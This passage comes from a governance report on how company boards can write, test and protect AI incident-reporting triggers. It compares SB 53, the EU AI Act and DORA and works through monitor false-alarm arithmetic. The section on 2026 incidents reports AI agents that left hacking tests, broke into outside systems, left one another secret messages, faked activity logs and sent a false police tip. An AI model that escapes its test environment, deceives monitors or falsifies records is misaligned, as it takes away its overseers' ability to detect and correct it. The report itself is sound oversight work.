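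The team discarded the other three. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged ricin plot in India. Legal exclusions covered the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets. In the last case, a company had allegedly failed to pass on a warning about a violent user, but AI had not caused the violence.

The espionage campaign was easy to assess because it was a distinct event with an obvious role for AI, and it immediately met the third criterion. The Grok images and the psychological harm were much harder because no single image or conversation would have passed. The team escalated both only after treating them as clusters. Both cases had to reach level 4 to pass, but on the scale's written descriptions they reached only level 3, in several categories of harm. The framework has no way to add categories together. The team seems to have judged the combined harm severe,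 which is sensible, but another assessor might not have.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every AI risk and that their walkthroughs involve judgment calls. They were also evaluating their own framework. The exercise is better evidence of why criteria fail than of how often they fail. All ten incidents were notable enough to become public, so it can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise over a company's ordinary bugs, or how they would perform on an incident that a company kept to itself.

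### Why criteria miss incidents

A trigger needs data and agreed definitions. Without an agreed definition of emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, nobody can measure it, and a limit on its rate is useless. Gomez and colleagues treat the need for data and definitions as a finding in its own right, because it explains why rule-makers end up with triggers for the harms that already have definitions. Definitions are lacking more generally. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new AI law, Matias and Zhang (2026) write that no standards exist for AI incidents at all.

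Missing data has the same effect. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and the team concludes that AI companies would not have found the pattern even if they had pooled all the data available to them.

The paper also identifies four design patterns that cause rules to miss incidents. One is to require confirmed harm before an incident must be reported, even when the danger is clear earlier. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. (The paper includes property damage, but that wording comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers.) A developer could watch someone copy its most dangerous model to an outside server and not have to report it. It might never learn of any harm that would require a report, because it can't see what the thief does next.

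A trigger that assesses each incident alone can miss cumulative harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together, so millions of moderately harmful images might never reach its threshold.

Some legal thresholds are also impractical to test. The EU AI Act counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. To monitor for one, a company would have to list every such obligation, decide what breaches it and identify the signs of a breach in its data. California's numerical thresholds are clear but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that would fall below them despite affecting 10,000 users and causing documented psychological harm.

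Finally, most rules are written for incidents that start and stop. The team calls harms without a beginning or an end "standing conditions", and admits that its own framework handles them badly. Psychological harm from chatbots is widespread and constant, so it either always meets the criteria, which makes escalation meaningless, or never does. Banks avoid this problem with fraud by expecting some losses, tracking them against a baseline and escalating when they pass a set tolerance.

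A tolerance trigger for AI would require agreeing on categories of harm, monitoring them continuously, and then setting limits. So far companies have published only snapshots. For example, Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of undermining users' judgment, in fewer than one in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A board with a tolerance trigger would have had to decide beforehand how large an increase it would tolerate.

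### What changes when a board receives the report

The eight criteria are for governments deciding whether an incident needs an international response. A board oversees one company, can stop a release the same day, and has to care about a serious failure even if it affects only one country. Several of the criteria therefore change.

Tarnbrook can drop the framework's questions about other countries. Under them, severe harm leads to "escalate" only if it also spreads across borders. Tarnbrook's directors need to know if Clerk bankrupts a bakery in one town, even though no foreign government does. A better question for them is whether the event affected anyone outside the company. The severity threshold should also be lower, since a single death involving the product is enough to make directors reconsider selling it.

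The three discarded cases would still matter to a board. Regulators may have no authority over military uses, but directors would want to know that an army was using their product to choose targets. The ricin plot would matter to the board of the company whose chatbot the suspects had used, even before anyone confirmed that the chatbot helped them. A strict causation test would exclude cases such as the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, where the allegation concerns what the company did with a warning.

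Near misses should rank higher for a board than they do in the framework, which gives them an "alert" at most. That ranking suits governments, which have many worse events to deal with. For a board, a near miss before release may be the most useful report it ever gets, because changing course is still easy.

Tolerance triggers also become easier to define, because Tarnbrook only has to compare this month's Clerk with last month's. Governments, by contrast, need shared definitions to compare companies, and Gomez and colleagues warn that without them each developer will quietly set its own baseline. Whoever chooses Tarnbrook's baseline also controls the trigger, so the directors should approve the baseline and every change to it.

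Grading an incident's severity is harder for a board than for an international body, which could employ specialists to place it on a five-point scale. A board of seven would have to ask the executives. Most of a board's triggers for automatic reporting therefore have to be facts that a junior employee can check, even if some of the reports turn out to be trivial.

Companies that deploy someone else's model also need their own triggers. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, because a developer cannot observe what happens to a model after people download it. Clerk's supplier might never hear about the city licensing office, which Tarnbrook's testers see in the logs.

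### Where three sets of rules draw the line

Boards can base their thresholds on existing laws. The table compares SB 53 with the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act and with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms. The European entries are based on Gomez and colleagues and on Fischer and Presta.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | DORA |
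|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Among general-purpose AI developers, those with the most powerful models | Financial firms |
| What counts | Weight theft, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or deception of the developer | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property | Computer-related incidents with a large enough impact |
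| Numbers | For catastrophic harm, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None | More than 10% of users or 100,000 clients; more than 24 hours; two or more EU countries; more than €100,000 |
| Adds related incidents together | No | No | Yes, if they share a root cause |

SB 53's best-known threshold, 50 casualties, applies directly to only one of its four kinds of incident. For weight theft and loss of control, one death or bodily injury is enough. The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if they discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Act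 requires developers of the most powerful models to report incidents "without undue delay". Under SB 53, developers must report incidents to a state agency, but the only information they must give directors is a quarterly update on employees' anonymous disclosures.

California may lower its thresholds. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended expanded incident reporting, independent safety testing, and emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In December, state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that her bill would also make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of the past year.

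DORA's numerical thresholds are the easiest for a board to copy, because an operations team can read most of the relevant figures off a screen. Tarnbrook might require a report if Clerk misfiles forms for more than 1% of customers, or if a fault lasts longer than a day. But these thresholds measure harm to a firm's own service and clients. An agent could break into a stranger's computer without harming any client or disrupting the service, so a board also needs triggers based on what the agent did.

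### Models that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems, shut it out, and announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own agents, which had left a test of their hacking skills to look for the test's answers (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Days after that, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

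None of these incidents clearly met California's threshold. Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against all four kinds of incident in SB 53 and ruled out three for lack of physical injury or massive damage, which left only deception. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though public accounts in July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply, because this test was for hacking skill. They were most doubtful that a breach with limited financial damage showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

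At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every computer security breach. That is a fair defence of a narrow law, since a state agency has to handle reports from every developer the law covers.

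Later evidence makes the decision look less secure. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on the incident in late August, and Mission Local writes that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear case of deceiving a monitor, so the argument now rests mostly on the catastrophe clause. Mission Local also reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition in laws that take effect in 2027, so a similar incident there would raise the same doubts.

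OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers Anthropic and raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape a test. Lawyers disagree on this question. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a reportable incident arguably did not cover it, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

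A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). If the law is this unclear about severity, executives have a lot of freedom to decide which incidents to report to the Commission.

DORA does not bind AI developers, and its thresholds would catch only some of the same events. OpenAI's agents were active for weeks, well past the 24-hour threshold. But in July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in a single message, which would not have met any of DORA's thresholds for clients, hours, countries or euros.

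The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA fits these cases better than any of the binding rules. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The guidance leaves out events in which an attacker directs the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. This exception makes sense for agencies studying how models misbehave by themselves, but a board shouldn't copy it. If a stranger tricks Clerk into sending away a customer's money, the directors need to know just as quickly.

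A board could have covered all four companies' cases with one trigger that applies before any harm occurs: *a model under test has reached a system outside the test environment*. Nobody would have had to prove deception or estimate the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object to state laws that require these judgments, because officials often can't make them without the information a report would provide. Directors also lack that information on the first morning of an incident.

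Even so, the trigger could not have produced a report until somebody noticed the incident. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Anthropic didn't detect the false police tip until late September, about two months after its model sent it. In Google's case, the people running the test worked for someone else, so a rule that binds only a company's own staff would not have covered them. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the AI firms' own announcements, and wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, training, testing and internal use.

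Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before Hugging Face announced the breach. A rule requiring automatic reports to the board of unexplained agent activity during tests might have alerted directors in time to pause the work. It might also have sent them many reports of harmless activity, and only OpenAI has the records needed to determine how many.

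## How is a trigger written and tested before deployment?

A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant in the United States has to write its triggers before it gets a licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls them emergency action levels. Its *Emergency Action Level Development* defines them as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for declaring one of four classes of emergency. One example is losing all AC power for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot. The operator on shift doesn't have to decide whether the power loss is serious, because engineers and regulators already have. An AI company can write its triggers the same way, though it has far less experience to draw on.

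### Eight things to write down

Suppose the first draft of Tarnbrook's rule told staff to inform the board of any "significant safety concern" about Clerk. The tester and the head of engineering could disagree about whether the eleven stray applications qualified, and neither could prove the other wrong. Published safety policies can be vague even when they specify a measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one developer that promised to measure its models' accuracy on named biology tests but didn't indicate what accuracy would be worrying.

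A usable trigger settles eight points in advance.

| Point | "Significant safety concern" | Tarnbrook's trigger for the test period |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Whatever seems significant | Clerk has submitted anything to an outside system that the test plan does not list |
| Data source | Not stated | The network log, which Clerk cannot edit |
| Threshold | Not stated | One submission |
| Who declares it met | In practice, the most senior person involved | Any tester who sees the log entry, or the program that scans the log |
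| Deadline | "Promptly" | 24 hours after an employee first sees the entry, or after the program flags it |
| Recipient | "The board" | The chair of the risk committee, or the named alternate |
| Default if nobody decides | Nothing happens | The alert goes to the chair, and the release waits |
| Who may amend it | Management | The board, by a recorded vote |

The triggering event has to be something a person can observe. A draft revision of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, the nuclear industry's guide to writing such triggers, calls for "objective criteria and observable values" that staff can assess easily. Tarnbrook can test its wording with little effort by giving two testers the same ten log extracts and asking each separately whether the trigger applies. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work.

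A trigger is only as reliable as the data it uses. Clerk's own summary of its actions would be a poor source, since agents in the Hugging Face incident reportedly faked parts of their activity logs. The Nuclear Energy Institute also warns against thresholds such as "off-scale high", because operators may not be able to tell that reading from a broken instrument. Similarly, an empty network log could mean that Clerk sent nothing or that the logging stopped, so Tarnbrook treats any gap of more than ten minutes as an alert.

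Software can declare a trigger met when the condition is simple. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for AI agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts patients by urgency. Its detectors fire when the agent's confidence falls below 0.8, when a vital sign is missing, or when recording a patient's details takes more than 300 seconds.

The nuclear rules are strictest about the deadline. CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*, a copy of the federal regulation, gives plants 15 minutes to declare an emergency, counted from when the readings become available to operators. It forbids them to treat those minutes as a "grace period" for fixing the plant to avoid a declaration. The industry guide allows one exception to the declaration requirement, when an operator promptly corrects the condition before anyone has declared an emergency.

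Tarnbrook should not copy that exception. A needless nuclear declaration can lead to an evacuation in which people may get hurt, whereas a needless report takes the chair ten minutes to read. The head of engineering fixed Clerk's network setting soon after hearing about the eleven applications, and under the nuclear exception he could have argued that there was nothing left to report. The guide's advice on emergencies that staff discover only after they have ended is a better model. In those cases, the plant does not declare an emergency, but it reports the event to the NRC within an hour of discovering it.

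Planned tests need an exception. For example, Tarnbrook may one day want to try Clerk on a real government website with the agency's permission. Nuclear plants don't declare an emergency when planned work meets a trigger, as long as the work goes as planned. Tarnbrook can get the same result, but only if it adds the website to the test plan before the test.

### From a risk tolerance to a number

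During testing, one stray submission is enough to set off the trigger. Once Clerk is on sale, some errors will happen every month, and the board has to decide how many to accept. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. They use aviation as their model, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance for AI too, but until then they want developers to state their own, because a developer that chooses its safeguards without a stated tolerance has still chosen a level of risk, and outsiders can't see what it is.

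A risk tolerance can't be observed directly, so the framework from the research group SaferAI translates it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the number of interactions each month in which users bypass them.

The developer sets risk thresholds and control thresholds in pairs. In an example that Campos and colleagues label fictional, if a model scores 60% on a hacking test called Cybench, the developer must keep its security at a specified level to hold the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the developer can't meet the control threshold, development stops until it can.

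The arithmetic is easier to see at Tarnbrook, again with invented numbers. Clerk will do 200,000 runs a month. The directors decide to tolerate an average of two unrequested filings a month, meaning forms that reach a government office although the customer never asked for them. Before any form goes out, a filter compares it with the customer's request and blocks it if the two don't match. The expected number of unrequested filings is the number of runs, times the share of runs in which Clerk attempts one, times the share of attempts that the filter misses:

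200,000 × 1/2,000 × 2% = 2

If Clerk attempts an unrequested filing in one run in 2,000, the filter has to stop 98% of the attempts. If an update raises that rate to one run in 1,000, the filter has to stop 99%. If the best filter Tarnbrook can build stops only 96%, the release has to wait until Clerk attempts an unrequested filing in no more than one run in 4,000.

The directors need both indicators because if the filter blocked 98 forms last month and 50 this month, Clerk may have improved or the filter may be failing. To tell which, Tarnbrook feeds the filter 1,000 planted bad forms every month and counts how many it stops. A result below 980 or an attempt rate above one in 2,000 goes to the risk committee.

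The directors could instead count actual unrequested filings. Each one would still trigger its own report, but the monthly total is a poor guide to whether anything has changed. A product that averages two a month will have four or more in about one month in seven by chance alone. Blocked attempts are about fifty times as common, so their total is steadier and shows a real change sooner.

This works because Tarnbrook can measure every term in the multiplication. For a risk such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, several of the terms would be experts' estimates. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts on which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. They concede that linking capabilities to risks is still difficult. A threshold on a hacking test is therefore more a convention than a calculated value.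 It is still useful because everyone can see when a model crosses it, but directors shouldn't treat the "1% a year" attached to it as a measurement.

### How many of the alerts would be real?

Tarnbrook also runs a monitor, a program that reads the record of every run and flags anything that looks like a serious event. To illustrate how often it would be wrong, suppose there are two serious events in a month of 200,000 runs. The monitor detects 90% of such events and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless runs.

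On average, the monitor catches 1.8 of the two real events each month and raises 20 false alarms, so 8% of its roughly 22 alerts are real. Most alerts are false, even though the monitor is right about 99.99% of harmless runs, because serious events are ten times rarer than its mistakes. A chair who received five alerts a week, eleven in twelve of them false, would probably soon stop opening them. At a developer with a billion runs a month, the same monitor would raise 100,000 false alarms.

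The usual remedy is to have a person or another program investigate each alert before it reaches the chair. If this second check passes on 95% of the real alerts and only 10% of the false ones, the chair receives about four alerts a month, few enough for her to read, and 46% of them are real.

Evidence from computer security suggests that the 10% is optimistic. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The agent kept 97.1% of the real alerts but also 26.6% of the false ones. The paper's figures for human analysts are 85–90% and 20–30%, respectively.

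| | Real alerts a month | False alerts a month | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| With the illustrative check | 1.7 | 2 | 46% |
| With a check as good as the SIR-Bench agent | 1.7 | 5.3 | 25% |

A director can still manage seven alerts a month, a quarter of them real. But most of the test cases in SIR-Bench were real attacks, so the agent's success rates may not hold when nearly all alerts are false alarms.

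The table omits events that never reach the chair. Tarnbrook would have 24 serious events a year, of which the monitor would miss two or three and the check would wrongly dismiss about one more. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies write down how many false alarms and misses they will accept, and count those that occur. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Tarnbrook therefore has to treat a customer's phone call as a data source for its triggers, on the same terms as the monitor.

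### The check brings discretion back

A second check solves the chair's problem by letting someone dismiss an alert as a false alarm, but this brings back management discretion at a lower level. An executive who can't block a report can still pressure the analyst who checks the alerts, give her too little time or, if a program does the checking instead, choose its settings.

The check can also fail without any pressure from management. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared AIDA, a new AI method of checking security alerts, with five earlier ones on 1,247 alerts. When an investigation retrieved no records, the earlier methods often dismissed a real attack, treating the lack of records as evidence that nothing had happened. Each earlier method had at least one empty search on between 97 and 208 of the 225 attacks. AIDA had one on only ten, but those ten included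 four of the seven attacks it wrongly dismissed.

To limit the checker's power, Tarnbrook automatically sends the chair any alert that nobody has resolved within 24 hours, with whatever evidence exists. An alert counts as resolved only when a named person has written down why it is harmless and attached the record that shows this.

This default removes the easiest way to suppress a warning, which is to leave it in a queue. It also makes understaffing visible, because if the only analyst goes on holiday and nobody covers for her, the chair starts getting all 22 alerts a month and will want to know why. The default can't prevent a quick, confident and wrong dismissal, but it ensures that every dismissal has a name and a reason that an auditor can read later.

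Escalating whatever is unresolved will produce extra false alarms. *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an AI agent that reviews the vital signs of patients at home, defends the agent's similar tendency to over-alert by arguing that clinicians can manage extra alerts but can't reverse a missed emergency. This argument applies to Tarnbrook only while the number of extra alerts stays small, because too many false alarms will hide a real one.

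Tarnbrook can skip the check for the most serious events. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes ranking an agent's failures by severity, probability and exposure, with people reviewing the top two levels of severity. Sidhu and colleagues would let companies merge duplicate alerts and filter out noise, but only by rules an auditor can inspect, and never for high-severity categories or kinds of anomaly the company has not seen before.

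Directors can track the share of reports that prove to be real, but they shouldn't reward anyone for raising it, because that would undo much of the above. The medical example in *Policy Cards* sets a target that clinicians should later judge 90% of escalations warranted. That may suit a clinic where many patients are ill. To reach 90% at Tarnbrook, the check would have to reject 99% of false alarms while keeping nearly all the real ones. No result in *SIR-Bench* comes near that, so the realistic way to hit the target would be to dismiss anything doubtful.

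### Trying the trigger out

Brown recommends tabletop exercises, in which the people involved talk through an invented incident, to test the triggers, the committee's decisions and the state of the records. The walkthroughs by Gomez and colleagues supply good questions for such an exercise: whether the rule would have required a report, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time.

Tarnbrook's exercise starts at six on a Friday evening. The practice website is down, the tester on duty is new, and the chair is on a flight. The first version of the story repeats the eleven applications, and the trigger works. The organiser then changes one detail, so that Clerk logs in to a customer's live tax account, reads last year's return and leaves without submitting anything. The directors would want to know about this, but the trigger is worded "submitted", so the new tester correctly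 concludes that she has nothing to report.

The tabletop exercise showed that "submitted anything to" was too narrow, so somebody suggests replacing it with "sent anything to". Before adopting the change, Tarnbrook runs the new wording over six months of old test logs. It proves far too broad, with several hundred matches, because loading a web page sends requests to outside servers that supply fonts, maps and advertising. The third version reads: *Clerk has logged in to, or submitted a form to, any outside system that the test plan does not list.* It matches four entries in the same logs, and the testers can explain all of them. This check can still miss problems, since old logs contain only what somebody chose to record.

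Tarnbrook also plants false alerts to check whether a real one would get through on an ordinary working day, which the other two tests don't show. The company secretary arranges for a false entry in the raw network log showing a login to an unlisted site, tells only the chair, and times how long the report takes to arrive. The entry has to go in at the start of the reporting path, because a test message sent straight to the chair's inbox would show only that the email works.

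Ten planted alerts are too few to learn much about the path, even if all ten arrive. A path that loses one alert in four would still deliver all ten about 6% of the time. Thirty out of thirty would be better evidence, because a path that loses even one in ten would deliver all thirty only about 4% of the time. Planted events also give Tarnbrook its only direct estimate of the monitor's detection rate. The 90% in the arithmetic above is a guess until someone hides a few dozen bad runs among the good ones and counts how many the monitor finds.

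Staff will learn that some alerts are planted, and may start to assume that an awkward one is a drill. Everyone therefore has to treat an alert as real until the company secretary says it is a drill, and she can say so only after the report has reached the chair.

People also forget rules under pressure, even if they did well in the exercise. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises against relying on operators' memory and suggests putting reminders in the procedures they already use in a crisis. Similarly, Tarnbrook's testers must answer a question in every bug report about whether Clerk logged in or submitted a form anywhere outside the test plan.

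### Changing a trigger

Triggers go out of date as Clerk gets new features and the monitor gets new software. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after every major change to the system, and logging each decision. But anyone who can recalibrate a threshold can also loosen it, and the people with the best technical reasons for changing a threshold are often the people it inconveniences.

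Nuclear regulation deals with this by requiring outside approval for the larger decisions. Under the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, the company must agree on a plant's first set of triggers with state and local authorities, and then the NRC must approve them. The company reviews the triggers with those authorities every year and needs the NRC's approval before replacing the whole scheme. Smaller changes follow a separate procedure.

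Tarnbrook has no such regulator, so the board takes that role. Management can tighten a trigger at any time and tell the directors afterwards, but it needs a board vote to loosen one, with the reason recorded in the minutes. Each version is numbered and dated, and the company secretary keeps the old ones. Reliable dates matter if anyone later asks what the company knew and when.

The board should also not loosen any trigger while it is deciding on a release. Campos and colleagues advise developers to set their thresholds before the final training run, partly to avoid the commercial pressure that builds as a release date approaches. In the weeks before March 2027, arguments for a looser trigger will come from people who have promised investors a launch. Some of those arguments may be good, but they can wait until the board has made its launch decision.

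A faulty monitor might start sending 200 false alarms a day in the last week before release, and making the chair read them would help nobody. Tarnbrook's rule lets engineers repair the monitor with the chair's written consent, provided that the old version keeps running alongside the new one and the company secretary keeps the old version's output. The directors can then check whether the repair also suppressed any real alarms.

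The freeze has to cover more than the sentence that states the trigger. The NRC expects plants to review changes to the explanatory notes for their triggers, because operators consult those notes when they classify an event. At Tarnbrook, somebody could alter what the trigger covers without editing it, by changing the definition of "outside system", the list of sites in the test plan, or the number of days the company keeps its logs. Any of these changes needs the same approval as a change to the trigger.

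### Events that nobody wrote down

A list of triggers covers only what its writers anticipated. If Clerk starts advising customers to hide income from the tax office, that won't set off a trigger for unusual logins or for filings the customer didn't request. A tester used to working from the list might even be less likely to report it, reasonably assuming that the directors have already said what they want to hear about.

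The nuclear scheme relies on instrument readings but also allows for judgment. The emergency director can declare an emergency that no trigger covers if the event reasonably fits the general definition of one of the four classes. Tarnbrook's list ends with a similar provision: *any other event that an employee believes is as serious as those above.* This wording is nearly as vague as "significant safety concern", but the vagueness does little harm because the clause can only add reports, and managers cannot use it to withhold them.

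The clause will probably catch less than hoped because, like whistleblowing, it depends on somebody being willing to speak. The board can also use it to find new triggers. If three reports made under the clause in a year concern tax advice, the board should write a trigger for tax advice.

### Gaming, and not looking

When a rule is precise, people can also see exactly how to avoid triggering it. GM's lawyers, whatever their reasons, settled one case for exactly the maximum they could approve without the general counsel. At Tarnbrook, a manager could add every government website in the country to the test plan, and any government site Clerk logged in to would then be a listed one. The directors therefore approve the test plan as well as the trigger.

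Deliberate ignorance is harder to deal with than clever wording. The surest way to avoid a report is never to collect the data. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers can see most hazards before anyone else but have the least institutional incentive to report them. A trigger must therefore come with a duty to monitor. The board already approves the list of what Tarnbrook logs, so switching off a log counts as loosening a trigger. Sidhu and colleagues add that the records should show any tampering.

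Someone independent of the engineers, such as internal audit, then has to look for reports that should have reached the chair and didn't. The alerts that the second check dismissed are a much better place to look than a random sample of runs. On the illustrative figures, there are only about 18 of these alerts a month, so the auditor can read every one and should find roughly one real event a year. With two serious events in 200,000 runs, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing either of them.

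The auditor also rereads the entries where testers decided the trigger did not apply. If a random sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the error rate among the rest is probably below 1%. The third source is customer complaints, which are useful because customers have no reason to care whether Tarnbrook ships on time. If a customer complains about a form she never requested and the company secretary's log has no matching report, the auditor asks the tester what they saw and whom they told.

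## Who should be named to receive the report?

Tarnbrook's trigger sends its report to the chair of the risk committee. A looser rule telling staff to inform "leadership" or "the board" would reach more people, but each could assume that someone else will act. Suppose the tester's message about the eleven applications goes to all seven directors on a Friday evening. Several assume the chair of the risk committee will deal with it, she assumes the chief executive already has, and by Monday everyone takes the silence as a sign that somebody is handling it. "Leadership" is an even worse choice of recipient because nobody can say exactly who belongs to it, and those most likely to answer are the executives whose discretion the reporting path exists to remove.

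### The seizure on the intercom

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). A student at New York University sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the strains of college life with what seemed to be other students, but the other voices were recordings. One speaker said he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing.

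Of 13 students who believed that they alone could hear a seizure victim, 11 went for help before his voice cut out about two minutes later. Only 16 of 26 did when they believed that one other person was listening, and 4 of 13 when they believed that four others were. By six minutes, when the experimenters stopped waiting, everyone in the first group had reported the seizure, but only 8 of the 13 in the last group had. The students who stayed in their rooms weren't callous, as many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

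These numbers suggest that extra listeners would have barely changed the victim's chance of getting help in those first two minutes, because each listener was less likely to act when others were present. A lone listener had an 85% chance of acting. If listeners act independently, the chance that at least one acts is 86% for two listeners at 62% each (1 − 0.38²) and 84% for five at 31% each (1 − 0.69⁵).

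The groups were small, and later work has qualified the result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Peter Fischer and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that people helped less when others were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot and colleagues, 2020) analysed security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and victims were more likely to get help when more bystanders were present.

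When a report is emailed to seven directors, none of them can see whether the other six have opened it, whereas bystanders in a street can see that nobody has acted yet. Barron and Yechiam (2002), in *Private E-mail Requests and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, found that people answered a simple emailed question more often, and more helpfully, when it was sent to them alone than when it was sent to five addresses. The effect probably also applies to people who send warnings. Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *The Voice Bystander Effect*, found that employees were less likely to raise a problem with a manager if they thought their co-workers knew about it too.

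Directors differ from students in a laboratory in that they know one another, can telephone each other, and have legal duties. None of these studies tested a board receiving an incident report, so nobody knows how large the effect would be there. But the remedy only adds one line to a policy, so a board doesn't need a precise estimate to justify it.

### Five possible recipients

The recipient has to be independent of the people whose work the report concerns, able to understand it, quick to reach, discreet, and in a position to act on it, but no candidate is best at all five.

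| Recipient | Independence | Technical competence | Speed | Confidentiality | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | Mixed, since executives often sit on it | Varies | Slow | Weakest, with the most readers | Greatest |
| Chair of the risk or audit committee | Good, if an independent director | Depends on one person | Fast | Good | Can call a meeting; may need others' votes |
| Lead independent director | Good | Often low | Fast | Good | Can gather the independent directors |
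| Safety committee | Good, if no executive sits on it | Usually the best on the board | Moderate | Fair | Depends on what the board has delegated |
| Outside trustee or ombudsman | Potentially the best | Varies | Uncertain, since the facts are inside the company | Good, if a contract requires it | Usually indirect |

The full board can stop almost anything and should hear of a serious incident soon, but it is a poor choice as the first recipient. At Tarnbrook, the chief executive sits on the board, so a report of doubts about the March release date would go straight to the person who promised that date.

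Even the chair of the board may be an executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, lists the company's president, Daniela Amodei, as chair of its board. Companies with an executive chair often have a lead independent director, chosen by the other independent directors to speak for them. This director is usually easy to reach and has the standing to call the others together, but may know very little about AI.

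A safety committee brings more expertise, and the White House's 2026 accord with AI companies also calls for a board committee. But a report sent to the committee goes to several people, so one member has to be responsible for answering it.

An ombudsman is someone outside the chain of command who hears complaints in confidence. The role suits an employee who wants to talk through a suspicion, but it is a poor fit for automatic reports. Under the International Ombuds Association's professional standards, telling an ombudsman something does not count as notifying the organisation. That rule protects the employee, but it lets the directors argue that nobody told them. An outside trustee with legal rights over the company, like the one Anthropic has, is a more serious candidate.

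Of the five qualities, technical competence is the easiest to add afterwards. The risk committee's chair needs to see that a tester has reported a login the test plan didn't list, call the committee together and hire an engineer who can explain why Clerk reached a live website. She can find an engineer within days. Independence can't be acquired that quickly, so the best first recipient for most companies is a committee chair who is an independent director. A second independent director should be the alternate, and the rest of the committee should receive the report soon after. If the report concerns the directors themselves, an outside body is better.

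### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

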